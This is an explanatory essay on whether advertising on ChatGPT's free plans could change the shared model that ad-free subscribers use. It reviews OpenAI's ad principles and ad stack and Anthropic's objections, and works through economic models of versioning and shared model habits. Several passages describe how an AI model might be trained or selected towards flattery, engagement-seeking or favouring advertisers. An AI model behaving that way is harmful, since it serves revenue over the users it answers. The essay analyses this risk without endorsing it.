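# How advertising on free plans can change an AI model that paying users share

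## One assistant, free and paid plans, and what providers promise about ads

AI assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. Each company offers its assistant in several plans, or tiers, which differ in price, limits and exposure to ads. OpenAI shows ads on ChatGPT's Free plan and its low-priced Go plan, but not on Plus or more expensive plans.

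Suppose a Plus subscriber asks ChatGPT which mattress to buy. No sponsored mattress appears under the answer, but the answer comes from a model that OpenAI had already trained for users of every plan, including the many who see ads. If the wish to earn money from ads affected that training, the subscriber gets that effect too.

A leak, as the term is used here, is a change in the answers ad-free users get that occurs because the provider earns money from ads on other plans. The change is measured against the answers the same subscriber would have got from a provider with no ad business. Comparing Free with Plus could miss a leak, because if both plans run on the same model, the leak changes both sets of answers and they can still match.

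### How a provider makes an assistant and serves it

Every large provider follows some version of these steps, though the details differ and companies keep many of them private.

1. First training. The provider takes a network with billions of adjustable numbers, its weights, and has it predict the next fragment of text over an enormous library of writing, correcting the weights after each error. The network that results has wide knowledge and no settled manner. This step costs far too much to repeat for each plan, so plans share it.
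2. Post-training. The provider now teaches the network to behave as an assistant, partly by showing it examples of good conversations. Habits form here: how long an answer runs, whether it names brands, whether it closes with an offer to do more. Plans usually share this step as well.
3. The reward signal. Much of post-training works by trial and score. The model produces several answers to one request, a scoring system gives each a number, and training shifts the weights towards whatever scored well. The score can come from human raters, from a second model that predicts what raters would prefer, from automatic checks, or from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down of ordinary users. Training pushes up whatever the score counts, including things its designers never meant to count. Because it acts on the weights, it acts on every plan that uses them.
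4. A/B tests. The provider gives a new version to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compares what the groups do: how they rate answers, how much they write, whether they come back. On a service where most people pay nothing, free users supply most of this behaviour unless the provider analyses the plans separately.
5. The release decision. Staff look at the test results, along with safety checks and benchmark scores, and pick the version that goes out. They commonly pick once for all plans.
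6. The choice of model by plan. Here the plans can part. Subscribers may get a larger model or higher limits, while free users may get a smaller one. Siblings in a model family still tend to share training data and scoring systems, so a different model is not necessarily a separately trained one.
7. The system prompt. At the start of each conversation the provider gives the model hidden instructions. These can differ by plan at almost no cost, and they change answers without touching the weights.

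Many differences between plans don't involve the model. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026), Free users could have three active scheduled tasks in August, and Plus and Pro users could also have ChatGPT respond whenever a new Gmail message arrived. These features are part of the software around the model, so a subscriber can have a visibly better product and still use the same weights (the model's learned numbers) as someone who pays nothing.

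### Ads in ChatGPT, from a test to a business

OpenAI turned to advertising with some reluctance and under financial pressure. In 2024 its chief executive, Sam Altman, called the combination of ads and AI "uniquely unsettling", according to NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026). The article also cites internal documents, obtained by The Information, projecting that the company would lose $14 billion by the end of 2026.

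OpenAI announced its advertising plans on 16 January 2026 in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026). The test began on 9 February for logged-in adults in the United States on the Free plan or the Go plan, which costs $8 a month there. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans still had no ads. Free users could also turn ads off in exchange for fewer free messages a day. Some people therefore avoid ads without paying, and they too would be affected if advertising changed the model they share.

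OpenAI's ad business grew quickly, reaching an annualized run rate of $1 billion (recent revenue scaled up to twelve months) by 31 August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). On 21 October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported ads in 89 countries, over 100,000 advertisers and more than 1.2 billion weekly users. The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* put the number of advertisers in late August at 20,000. It gives the number of countries as 83, but its own figure of 63 in September plus the 26 new ones makes 89.

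The newest figures come from remarks Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, made in early December, reported in EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Friar put the annualized run rate for ChatGPT ads at $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday, 30 November. The second figure may reflect a shopping peak. OpenAI expects about $35 billion in total revenue in 2026, so ads remain a small part of its income, but ad income has at least doubled since August.

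How advertisers pay matters more for the shared model than how much they pay. At first OpenAI charged for views. The Next Web's *OpenAI's ChatGPT ads just went cost-per-click* reports that in March a leaked sales document from an ad-buying firm offered a thousand views for as little as $15, a quarter of the launch price. At those rates each view brought in 1.5 to 6 cents, and a user would have had to see roughly 130 to 530 ads in a month to bring in as much as a month of Go. In May OpenAI added bidding per click, which it announced in *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026). By the end of August most campaigns bid on clicks or on outcomes such as purchases.

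Under per-click pricing the arithmetic is roughly this:

ad revenue = conversations × ads per conversation × clicks per ad × price per click

The assistant's behaviour can change the first three terms. People who enjoy their conversations come back for more. A conversation that drifts towards things to buy has room for more ads. An answer that leaves a need half met may make the sponsored link below it more attractive. None of this is evidence that OpenAI trains its models to raise any of these terms. But OpenAI would earn more from a model that raised them, so its promises matter a good deal.

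### OpenAI's five principles

The January announcement contains five principles, including mission alignment, which ties advertising to the aim of making AI more accessible. Under conversation privacy, OpenAI promises to keep chats from advertisers and not to sell them users' data. Under choice and control, it promises to let people switch off personalization and to always offer some way to avoid ads, including an ad-free paid plan. That last commitment doesn't cover every paid plan. Go already has ads, and DeepLearning.AI's *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that OpenAI left itself room to put them on other paid plans.

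The other two principles bear directly on leaks. Under the heading of answer independence, OpenAI wrote, "Ads do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you." On a narrow reading, this means that the ad on the screen does not affect the text above it. A company could keep that promise and still let its ad business shape training, because no particular ad would be influencing any particular answer. In the next sentence, OpenAI makes a broader claim, that it optimizes answers for what is most helpful to the user. "Optimized" refers to training and selection, and if it covers the reward signal and the release decision, it rules out a leak. OpenAI did not say how it measures helpfulness, or whether staff also consider any measure of use or revenue when they choose between two versions of a model.

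Under "long-term value," OpenAI says, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," and adds that it puts trust and user experience ahead of revenue. This is a real commitment, and anyone with access to the company's metrics could in principle check it. But time spent is only one measure of use. The number of conversations, the number of messages and the share of users who return the next day can all rise while minutes per visit stay flat, and the revenue formula above uses conversations rather than minutes.

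When OpenAI restated the principles in February, its entry on long-term value described how ads could help people find products and left out the sentence about time. That sentence presumably still stands, because the February post describes the test as putting the January principles into practice.

In May, OpenAI's Asad Awan told reporters that ads "do not influence the core organic model" of ChatGPT, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). Taken at face value, this statement rules out more than the January wording does, but it is a single remark at a press briefing.

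### How the ad system works, and where its separation stops

OpenAI's engineers published *How we built ChatGPT's novel ad stack for user trust and relevance* on the company's *Engineering* page on 21 October. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), the central design choice is that one system writes the reply and another selects the ad. This is partly for reliability, since the reply still arrives if the ad service runs late or fails.

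The ad system first turns the context of the conversation into search queries and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar meanings close together. It uses these to search an index of ads for close matches. A language model with its own post-training then interprets the chat and nominates candidate ads. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, describes this model as an orchestrator that follows a user's intent over several turns, and reports that the process includes an auction. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the signals include the ad's text, the page it links to and the advertiser's hints about fitting topics. If the user allows personalization, they also include signals from the user's wider use of ChatGPT.

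MarTech's *OpenAI tests multi-advertiser ad placements in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI chose a second-price auction for a test in which several advertisers share one placement. The highest bidder wins but pays only slightly more than the second-highest bid, so with bids of $3 and $2 for a click, the winner pays a little over $2. Placement guardrails can also keep ads out of a conversation. *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a summary of a company announcement from 5 October, gives emotionally vulnerable and sensitive contexts as examples.

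Information flows from the conversation to the ad system, and the promise of answer independence is that none flows back. The design supports that promise well during serving, meaning everything between a user's question and the finished screen, because a model that never receives the ad cannot tailor its answer to it.

By the time a user types a question, the reward signal has already shaped the model's weights and staff have already chosen which version to release. A provider could therefore keep ads completely separate from replies and still train the reply model on a score that favours frequent visits. This matters a great deal for the subscriber with the mattress question, because a Plus account has no ads to keep separate. Any influence from advertising reaches that subscriber through training, release or instructions.

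OpenAI post-trained the nominating model to pick ads, so it must have started from an earlier network. Even if the assistant was built from the same network, what the nominating model learned about picking ads stays in that model. It would reach the assistant only if OpenAI merged the two models or used data from one to train the other.

Outside researchers have started to study the ads. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examines who sees them on the free and low-cost plans. Ads can be delivered fairly or unfairly without affecting the answers the model gives subscribers.

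### Anthropic's case against ads

In February 2026, as ChatGPT's ad test began, Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads. Anthropic sells a rival product and stood to gain from the contrast, so its argument is better judged on its merits than taken on trust. *Claude is a space to think* presents the argument in two parts, one about advertisers and one about engagement.

The part about advertisers uses the example of a user who mentions trouble sleeping. An assistant with no stake in ads would go through possible causes such as stress, habits or the bedroom. One funded by ads would also consider whether the conversation is a chance to make a sale. Anthropic grants that helping the user and making a sale are often compatible. It worries about the cases where they aren't, and about users who can no longer tell which kind of case they are in.

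OpenAI's separation of ads from answers directly addresses the worry that ads will influence answers, but it does less to address the worry about engagement. Anthropic argues that even ads in a separate box, with no influence on the text, would create an incentive to optimize for how long people use the assistant and how often they return. This may not be what helps them. As Anthropic writes, "The most useful AI interaction might be a short one." OpenAI's pledge mentions only time spent, not how often people return.

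A company that relies on subscriptions also has an incentive to keep people engaged, since people who stop using a product stop paying for it. But under a flat subscription, an extra message from a loyal customer uses computing power and brings in no revenue, while on a plan with ads it gives the provider another chance to show one. Anthropic earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, so it has some incentive to encourage engagement, but that incentive weakens once a customer is content to renew.

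Anthropic also argues that nobody yet understands well how the goals a developer sets shape a model's behaviour, so ad incentives could have "unpredictable results". This is a reason to doubt that good intentions at OpenAI would be enough to keep ads from affecting the model. Anthropic adds that, historically, advertising incentives in ad-supported products tend to expand once they become part of revenue targets, and limits that were clear at the start become less clear.

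ChatGPT's first ten months with ads partly support that second point. The test started with ads at the bottom of answers. By September OpenAI was also testing Sponsored Agents, announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI*, which let a user who clicks an ad start a conversation with an agent that a business sponsors. In October OpenAI announced a test of visual ads during image generation. Its ad leaders told Debra in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that they wanted ads to be "very native." These changes expand the number and form of ads, but they are not evidence that the answers have changed. OpenAI has repeated at each stage that ads remain separate from answers.

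Anthropic did not rule out revisiting the decision, but it promised to be open about its reasons if it ever needed to. It also accepted that other companies might reasonably choose differently.

The other large providers fall between these positions. Google said in mid-January 2026 that it had no current plans for ads in the Gemini app (Goldman, 2026, *ChatGPT tests ads as a new era of AI begins*). Microsoft has shown ads in its chat assistant since 2023. Meta announced in October 2025 that it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalize ads on its social networks, so the chat earns money even if no ad appears in it. Elon Musk told advertisers in August 2025 that xAI would put ads in the answers of its assistant, Grok. Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine, began testing sponsored follow-up questions in late 2024 and stopped taking new advertisers the following year. The field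 moves fast, and any of these companies may have changed course since.

### Two kinds of bias and five routes

Anthropic's two worries involve different distortions, and each needs different evidence. Advertiser bias means answers favour companies that pay or avoid what those companies dislike. For example, when a subscriber asks about mattresses, the assistant might mention a brand with a large ad budget more often than its merits warrant. Engagement bias means answers are shaped to make people stay longer or return more often than helps them. The same subscriber might have a pleasant, flattering conversation about sleep that mentions no brands but ends with an invitation to continue tomorrow.

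An investigator can look for advertiser bias by counting how often the assistant recommends the company that gains from it. Engagement bias has no such beneficiary. It can also arise without ads, because providers want to keep their customers, so finding it in a model doesn't show that advertising on free plans affected the model. The investigator would also have to show that ad revenue made the bias worse.

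Either bias could reach an ad-free plan by five routes.

Instructions are the most direct way for advertising to change an assistant's answers. A provider could use the system prompt to tell the model to mention certain partners or to suggest a next step after every answer. System prompts can differ by plan, so this affects subscribers only if the provider uses the same prompt for everyone.

Ads can also influence a model through its training data, though this happens more slowly and is harder to see. Depending on the provider's data policy, conversations from plans with ads may be used to train the next model. Some of those conversations will have been shaped by an ad the user had just seen, or will have continued with a sponsored agent. A model trained on them may pick up a bias from them, even if no one at the company intended it.

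Ad incentives could enter the reward signal openly, if the score counted clicks or return visits. They could also enter less visibly, if raters or users gave high marks to warm, agreeable answers that also bring people back. A provider that sells ads would then have less reason to correct the inflated scores, because return visits bring in ad revenue.

Choosing releases by return visits can make a model more engaging even when its training reward doesn't favour engagement. Suppose a team trains ten candidate models only for helpfulness, and their effects on return visits vary randomly, in a bell curve, around the current model's. If staff release the candidate with the most return visits, the expected gain is about one and a half standard deviations. The next set of candidates starts from that new level, so repeating the choice over a year of releases can shift the model far towards engagement.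 If the return visits they measure are mostly those of free users, the model shifts towards what keeps free users coming back, and subscribers get the same model.

Finally, content rules are the provider's decisions about which subjects the assistant will discuss and in what tone. Advertisers have long cared about what appears next to their names. OpenAI has so far responded by changing where ads appear rather than what the assistant says. It keeps ads away from unsuitable chats, lets qualifying advertisers list phrases to avoid, and is developing brand-suitability pilots with the measurement firms DoubleVerify and IAS. Conversations unsuitable for ads therefore earn no ad revenue, which gives the provider a reason to prefer a blander assistant. If OpenAI ever acted on that reason in post-training, Plus subscribers would get the blander assistant too, even on subjects where they would never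 have seen an ad.

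## Economic theory: how ads on free plans change what subscribers pay and get

Ads on a free plan can raise what subscribers pay even if they don't change the model's answers. Subscribers can switch to the free plan, so the better it is, the less the provider can charge for the paid one. Ads make the free plan a worse alternative for people who dislike them, but they also give the provider a reason to offer a free plan and improve it. Economists have analyzed both effects in older industries, mostly in work on versioning, which means selling one product at several quality levels so that customers sort themselves by how much they will pay.

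### Why a good cheap version holds down the premium price

Shapiro and Varian (1998), in *Versioning*, describe a seller of information with 40 impatient customers and 60 patient ones. The impatient customers will pay $100 for immediate information and $40 for delayed information. The patient ones will pay $50 for immediate information and $30 for delayed. The seller can't tell them apart, so it sets a price for each version and lets people choose.

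The seller would like to charge $100 for the immediate version and $30 for the delayed one. But an impatient customer would gain $10 by buying the delayed version, which is worth $40 to them, and nothing by buying the immediate version at $100, so the seller has to cut the immediate price to $90. It then earns $5,400, compared with the $5,000 it could earn by selling the immediate version to everyone at $50. If it could tell which type each customer was, it would earn $7,000.

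Economists call that $10 an information rent, which is the amount a seller must leave to impatient customers because it cannot tell how impatient they are. The seller can shrink the rent by making the cheap version worse. Suppose a longer delay lowers the cheap version's value to $28 for patient customers and $33 for impatient ones. The seller earns $2 less on each sale of the cheap version, but it can now charge impatient customers $95 for the immediate version, $5 more than before, although that version has not changed. Its revenue rises to $5,480.

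Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, proved a general form of this. In their model, higher quality costs more to make, and a monopolist posts a list of qualities and prices. If the last bit of quality in the cheap version is worth just what it costs to make, removing it costs the seller almost nothing and lets the seller raise the price for everyone who buys the better version. So the monopolist always makes the cheap version worse than a competitive market would, and sometimes drops it altogether. The keenest customers still get full quality, but the price they pay depends on the quality of the cheap version.

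In *Damaged Goods*, Deneckere and McAfee (1996) studied manufacturers that deliberately damage part of their output so they can sell two qualities. Varian (1997), in *Versioning Information Goods*, retells their example of an IBM laser printer that printed five pages a minute instead of ten because a chip made it wait. He also quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit, who wrote that a railway company left its third-class carriages without a roof to scare richer passengers away from them, not because it wanted to hurt the poor.

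Damaging a product in this way can still leave everyone better off. If the seller would otherwise have served only its richest customers, the damaged version brings in new buyers and can also force the seller to charge the richest customers less.

Selling a deliberately worse version doesn't always raise profit, though. McAfee (2007) showed in *Pricing Damaged Goods* that if both versions cost the same to supply, and every customer values the worse one at the same fraction of the better one, the seller earns most by offering just one. A damaged version works best when the damage matters little to people who would pay little and a lot to people who would pay a lot. Message limits on an AI assistant fit that description well, because a cap that would stop a programmer by mid-morning doesn't affect someone who asks three questions a week.

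### An example with 120 users

In an invented example, an assistant has 20 heavy users and 100 light users, and serving them costs nothing. Full service is worth $30 a month to a heavy user and $2 to a light user. A limited plan is worth $12 to a heavy user and $1 to a light user. Ads lower the limited plan's value by $4 for a heavy user and $1 for a light user, and the provider earns $2 a month from each person who sees them. People who are indifferent between two choices take the one the provider prefers.

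| Offered alongside full service | Price of full service | Each heavy user keeps | Each light user keeps | Provider's monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $30 | $0 | $0 | $600 |
| Limited plan, free, no ads | $18 | $12 | $1 | $360 |
| Limited plan for $1, no ads | $19 | $11 | $0 | $480 |
| Limited plan, free, with ads | $22 | $8 | $0 | $640 |

Heavy users who value the paid service at $30 and the free plan at $12 won't pay more than $18 for the paid service. Ads reduce the free plan's value to them to $8, so the provider can raise the price to $22. It then collects $440 from heavy users and $200 from advertisers.

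Heavy users never see the ads, but adding ads to the free plan raises their price from $18 to $22. With no free plan at all, they would pay $30. So whether advertising hurts them depends on what the provider would have done without it. On these numbers, a provider that cared only about this month's revenue would have had no free plan, so ads cut the subscriber's bill by $8. But ChatGPT had a free plan without ads for more than three years, and a company may run one at a loss to win future subscribers or to keep people away from rivals. For a company like that, the better starting point is the second row, a free plan without ads, and ads raise the bill by $4.

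The abstract of *When Is Versioning Optimal for Information Goods?* says that adding a lower version raises profit if that version would reach a larger share of the market than the full version, with each sold alone at its most profitable price. Without ads, the limited plan alone earns the most at $12, when only the 20 heavy users buy it, and full service alone reaches the same 20. With ads, the limited plan alone earns the most at a price of zero, when all 120 users take it. Advertising therefore makes the free plan worth running here, as long as each viewer brings in more than $1.60 a month.

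The example also shows why a provider might choose not to improve its free plan. Suppose an improvement would make the limited plan worth $3 more to heavy users. The provider would have to lower the price of full service to $19 and would lose $60 a month. The improvement would be profitable only if it also raised ad revenue by more than 60 cents per light user. A provider whose free users see ads therefore has to know how much more advertisers would pay for better conversations.

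### Advertisers as the other customers

A free plan with ads has two sets of customers, users and advertisers, and the provider needs both. Rochet and Tirole (2003), in *Platform Competition in Two-Sided Markets*, analysed such businesses, including software, media and payment systems. The seller has to choose how much to charge in total and how to divide the charges between the two sides. Rochet and Tirole point out that makers of video game consoles treat players as a loss leader and earn their money from game developers, while companies that sell operating systems have done the opposite.

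In a cross-subsidy, revenue from one group of customers pays for service to another. A free plan without ads needs money from subscribers or investors. If the plan carries ads, advertisers pay some of its cost, and if they pay enough, the plan can help fund what subscribers get. A plan that is free to users therefore doesn't necessarily lose money.

Broadcasting is the classic case. In *Market Provision of Broadcasting*, Anderson and Coate (2005) found that a market can produce either too much advertising or too little, depending on how much ads annoy viewers, how easily one programme substitutes for another, and how much advertisers gain from reaching people. Letting broadcasters charge viewers can reduce the total benefit to society. An earlier version, *Market Provision of Public Goods*, noted that the market comes close to the efficient result under some conditions.

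Their findings count against the idea that ads always make a service worse and subscriptions always make it better. However, broadcasting differs from an AI assistant because one more viewer costs a broadcaster nothing, while every answer an assistant gives uses computing power.

### A model of ads and subscriptions for AI assistants

In menu models of advertising, a company offers several combinations of price and ads, and people choose among them. The model closest to ChatGPT is in *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, October 2026). The paper builds on earlier work that includes Susumu Sato's 2019 analysis of freemium pricing and a 2022 paper by Levi DeValve and Saša Pekeč about people who differ in how much they dislike ads. Its main addition is that the company also decides how good an assistant each user gets.

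For each user, the provider chooses a quality *q*, an ad intensity *α* between 0 and 1, and a price *T*. Quality can mean a larger model, more computing per answer or higher usage limits. Users differ in one number, *θ*, which measures how much they value quality and is spread evenly from 0 to 1. A user's net benefit is

θ × q × (1 − δα) − T

Here *δ* is the share of quality that a full load of ads destroys. Ads might lower quality by steering a recommendation towards a worse product, making people trust the answer less, or making them hold back details the assistant needs. On the last point, Ji and colleagues cite a survey by the research firm Zappi in which 27% of 1,000 American users of AI assistants said ads would make them less willing to use personalization.

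The provider earns the subscription price plus ad revenue, and pays a cost of q²/2, so each further improvement costs more than the last. Ad revenue has two parts:

λqα + r(α − α²/2)

The first part grows with quality, because a more capable assistant may learn more about what the user wants to buy and so match ads better. Most of the results depend on *λ*, the size of that effect. The second part comes from showing ads at all.

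To decide whether to improve a user's service, the provider needs to know the improvement's virtual value, which Mussa and Rosen called marginal revenue. This is what the user would pay for one more unit of quality (θ), minus what the provider would lose by having to charge less to everyone who values quality more than that user does. For a population with distribution *F* and density *f*, it is θ − (1 − F(θ))/f(θ). When users are spread evenly, it is 2θ − 1.

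A user at θ = 0.4 values one more unit of quality at 0.4, but 60% of users value it more, and improving the cheap plan forces the provider to charge all of them less. The virtual value is 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, so without ads the provider gives this user nothing useful, even though the user would have paid something for a useful plan. The same holds for everyone in the bottom half.

Ad revenue can reverse that decision. Ji and colleagues illustrate their results with δ = 0.6, λ = 0.2 and r = 0.15. At those values, a full load of ads leaves 40% of the quality intact, which shrinks the loss from 0.2 to 0.08, and advertisers add 0.2. The total is now positive, so the provider supplies a quality of 0.12, on a scale where the keenest subscriber gets 1. Ads leave the user with less than half of that quality, which is still better than no service.

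The formulas divide users into four groups at these values. The comparison is with the best menu the same provider could offer without ads.

| Users, from least to most keen | Ads | Service compared with subscriptions only | Effect on users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest 25% | Full | Still nothing useful | None |
| Next 42% | Full | Higher quality supplied, for many where there was none | Gain |
| Next 18% | Some | Lower quality | Lose |
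| Top 15% | None | The same quality at a higher price | Lose |

A user at θ = 0.75, in the third group, would get a quality of 0.50 under subscriptions alone. When the provider also offers plans with ads, it supplies 0.43, and the ads reduce the quality the user experiences to about 0.24. Because this makes the middle plan a worse alternative for subscribers to the top plan, the provider can charge them more. At these values, the subscriber who values quality most pays about 5% more for an unchanged service, and the ad-free subscriber who values it least pays about 8% more.

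In this illustration, users as a group lose about a sixth of their total benefit, even though more of them gain than lose. The provider gains more than users lose overall. Ji and colleagues prove that total welfare, counting users and the provider but not advertisers, rises throughout the range they study. This strongly supports advertising, but total welfare can rise even when some subscribers lose money to the provider.

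This seems to conflict with the 120-user example, where heavy users were better off with ads than with no free plan. The results differ because the example's invented population has nobody between light and heavy users. Without ads, its provider sells only one plan, so heavy users have no fallback until ads create one. In the larger model, people in the middle have decent plans even without advertising, and ads make those plans worse. So advertising helps subscribers when it creates a cheaper alternative and hurts them when it makes an existing one worse.

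ChatGPT's menu of plans has elements of both. OpenAI added ads to a free plan that had none, which makes that plan less attractive. But in January it presented ads as a way to let more people use its tools with fewer usage limits, which makes a plan more attractive. Which effect is larger for a typical Plus subscriber depends on how much they mind ads and how often they run into the limits.

### Ad limits, cheaper computing and merging plans

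A regulator might cap how much advertising a plan can carry. If the provider changed nothing else, users could only gain. But it would also change its plans' quality and prices, so a cap reduces both the harm from ads and the revenue that pays for service on the lowest tier.

In one case that Ji and colleagues calculate, ads are very destructive (δ = 0.9) and quality matters a lot to advertisers (λ = 0.5). A cap at 78% of the maximum ad load gives users a total benefit of 0.049, compared with 0.042 under a complete ban and 0.032 with no limit. The cap preserves some of the ad revenue that pays for better cheap plans, while stopping ads from ruining those plans. Subscribers then have better alternatives, so the provider has to leave them more of what their service is worth.

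The 78% figure is not a recommendation. Whenever some users get no useful service even with ads, as in the four-group illustration, limiting ads to slightly below the level the company would choose without a limit makes users worse off as a group, because it cuts off some people whom ad revenue had only just made worth serving. To set a good limit, a regulator would have to know how destructive the ads are and how much quality is worth to advertisers, and outsiders don't know either for ChatGPT.

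When cheaper computing lowers the cost of quality, no user in the model gets worse service or sees more ads, and the ad-free group grows. Ad revenue can still rise, because better conversations make the remaining ads more valuable. In one numerical example, halving the cost of quality raised ad revenue by about 3.6%. Growth in an assistant's ad revenue is therefore weak evidence that its users are seeing more ads.

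When *λ* is high enough, the plans can merge into one. Ji and colleagues show this by replacing the even spread of users with three groups of equal size and putting a fixed ceiling on quality. As *λ* rises, the number of different plans with useful service goes from two to three, back to two, and finally to one. With the middle group at θ = 0.75 and δ = 0.9, the provider adds a useful plan for the lowest group once *λ* passes 0.15. The top two plans merge at 0.95, and all three become one at 1.15, when everyone gets the best quality, a full load of ads and a price of zero.

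Subscribers who pay to avoid ads would lose that option. This would happen only if advertisers valued an extra unit of quality at more than 1, the value the keenest user places on it. ChatGPT's ads still bring in a small part of OpenAI's revenue, so such a merger seems distant, but revenue alone isn't enough to determine *λ*.

### How well the assumptions fit

The model has a single provider, but real subscribers can switch to a rival. In the 120-user example, suppose a rival offers a free plan without ads that heavy users also value at $12. The first provider's price for full service then drops from $22 back to $18, however many ads it puts on its own free plan. Competition therefore protects subscribers better if rivals keep good plans free of ads than if they all adopt advertising. Ji and colleagues include a limited analysis of competition, in which ad-free plans still become more expensive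 and plans with some ads still become cheaper, but it doesn't establish how actual rivals would set their prices.

Users in the model also differ only in how much they value quality. Those who value it most lose most from ads, and they pay to avoid them. The model leaves out people like a student with little money who strongly dislikes ads, or a well-paid professional who hardly notices them. If many people are like that, plans will sort users less neatly, and the predicted price changes may be smaller or affect different people.

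The central number, *λ*, is also an assumption. Google and Microsoft both describe using the content of AI conversations to choose ads, so it is plausible that a better assistant earns more per ad. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that these practices do not prove that better quality causes higher ad revenue. Without that causal link, ads in their model would still bring in revenue but would give the provider no reason to supply useful service to the bottom half.

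Some parts of quality can differ from user to user, though not necessarily all. Usage limits and computing per answer clearly can. In January, OpenAI's plan comparison listed a context window of 16,000 tokens for Free, 32,000 for Go and Plus, and 128,000 for Pro. The context window is the amount of text the model can take into account at once, and a token is a word or a fragment of one. A company can adjust numbers like these plan by plan, much as IBM could slow down one printer and leave the other alone.

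The best argument that subscribers benefit from ads is that ad revenue can help pay for research. Once a company has paid to develop a better model, it can offer the improvement on every plan without paying for the research again. The economic model of *q* and *α* leaves this out because it includes only a per-user cost of quality.

The 120-user example can show the effect. Suppose an upgrade would cost $50 a month. For heavy users, it would add $3 to the value of full service and $1 to the value of the limited plan. The provider could raise its price by only $2, because the free alternative would improve as well, and would collect $40 more from subscribers. If the free plan had no ads, the upgrade would lose money. Now suppose it also makes each free user worth 20 cents more to advertisers. That brings in another $20, the provider goes ahead, and each heavy user gets $3 more value for $2.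 (A provider with no free plan would also buy the upgrade, but it would raise its price by the full $3 and leave subscribers with nothing extra.)

Advertising could matter even more if subscriptions alone could not cover a company's fixed costs. The comparison between a menu with ads and one without assumes that the provider stays in business either way. If it would otherwise close or stop developing new models, subscribers could be better off with ads even if they paid 5% more. They would still depend on the company to spend its ad revenue on better models, which the theory does not guarantee.

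All these effects concern prices, limits and capability, and a more expensive Plus plan would not by itself be a leak. The theory also can't rule out a leak, because Ji and colleagues define a plan with no ads as one that advertising does not degrade. In their model, the user gets the full quality *q* when *α* is zero. That is a reasonable simplification for a study of prices, and it would be correct if the provider could set everything about the assistant separately for each plan. The provider can set a different message limit for each plan, but a habit trained into shared weights has to be the same for everyone who uses them.

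## Economic theory: choosing one model behaviour for two groups of users

Free users and subscribers share a model, so they also share its habits, such as how readily it flatters people, prolongs a chat or names brands, and how bluntly it tells users they are wrong. The provider can adjust some of these habits for one plan with a system prompt, but has to choose a single setting for the rest. The setting that earns the most from one group may reduce revenue from the other.

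### A compromise between two sources of revenue

A simple economic model shows what a provider would do if it cared only about revenue. In it, *b* measures the strength of one habit of the AI model, such as prolonging chats. Ad revenue is highest at *b* = 1 and subscription revenue is highest at *b* = 0. Each kind of revenue falls in proportion to the square of the distance from its peak, so doubling the distance quadruples the loss. The squared loss is a reasonable approximation for small moves, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak.

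Suppose there are *Nf* free users and *Np* subscribers. *Kf* is the monthly ad revenue the provider loses per free user if the habit sits at 0 instead of 1, and *Kp* is the monthly subscription revenue it loses per subscriber if the habit sits at 1 instead of 0. Compared with giving each group its own ideal setting, the provider loses

NfKf(1 − b)² + NpKp b²

Raising *b* slightly recovers ad revenue at a rate of 2NfKf(1 − b) and loses subscription revenue at a rate of 2NpKp b. The provider does best where the two rates are equal, which gives

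b = NfKf / (NfKf + NpKp)

The result is a weighted average of 1 and 0, and each group's weight is its size times its sensitivity.

In an invented example with 20 free users for every subscriber, *Kf* is 5 cents and *Kp* is $4. Per subscriber, the ad side has a weight of 20 × $0.05 = $1 and the subscription side has a weight of $4, so *b* is 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. If ad revenue becomes ten times as sensitive to the habit, the ad side's weight rises to $10 and *b* rises to 10/(10 + 4), or about 0.71.

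The provider moves away from zero even in the first case, where subscribers have four times the weight, because a small move costs it almost nothing. Going from 0 to 0.01 loses 0.04 cents of subscription revenue per subscriber and brings in about 2 cents from ads. In this model, any ad revenue that responds to the habit produces some leak.

### When two models are worth more than one

Write *x* for NfKf and *y* for NpKp. If the provider trained a separate model for each group, it would avoid the whole loss from compromising, which at the best shared setting is xy/(x + y). These are the two cases, in dollars a month per subscriber:

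| Ad sensitivity per free user | x | y | Shared setting b | Subscription revenue lost | Gain from separate models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $1 | $4 | 0.2 | $0.16 | $0.80 |
| 50 cents | $10 | $4 | 0.71 | $2.04 | $2.86 |

With 50 million subscribers, the gain would be about $480 million a year in the first case and $1.7 billion in the second. A provider that cares only about profit separates the models when the gain exceeds the extra cost of building and running two.

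The gain also equals *y* times *b*, so the cost of separation limits the size of the leak. If separation costs $1 a month per subscriber and *y* is $4, the provider will accept a shared setting of up to 0.25 and split the models above that. If separation costs $4 or more, the provider will never split them.

Giving each group its own model would make free users worse off. In the first case, their setting would rise from 0.2 to 1, because only sharing a model with subscribers kept the habit weak.

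### The two revenues at OpenAI

The ratio of 20 to 1 is close to the real one. *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's figures of more than 900 million weekly users and over 50 million consumer subscribers, or about 17 other users for each subscriber. Weekly users have since passed 1.2 billion. The subscriber count presumably includes people on the Go plan, who see ads, so the number of ad-free subscribers is smaller.

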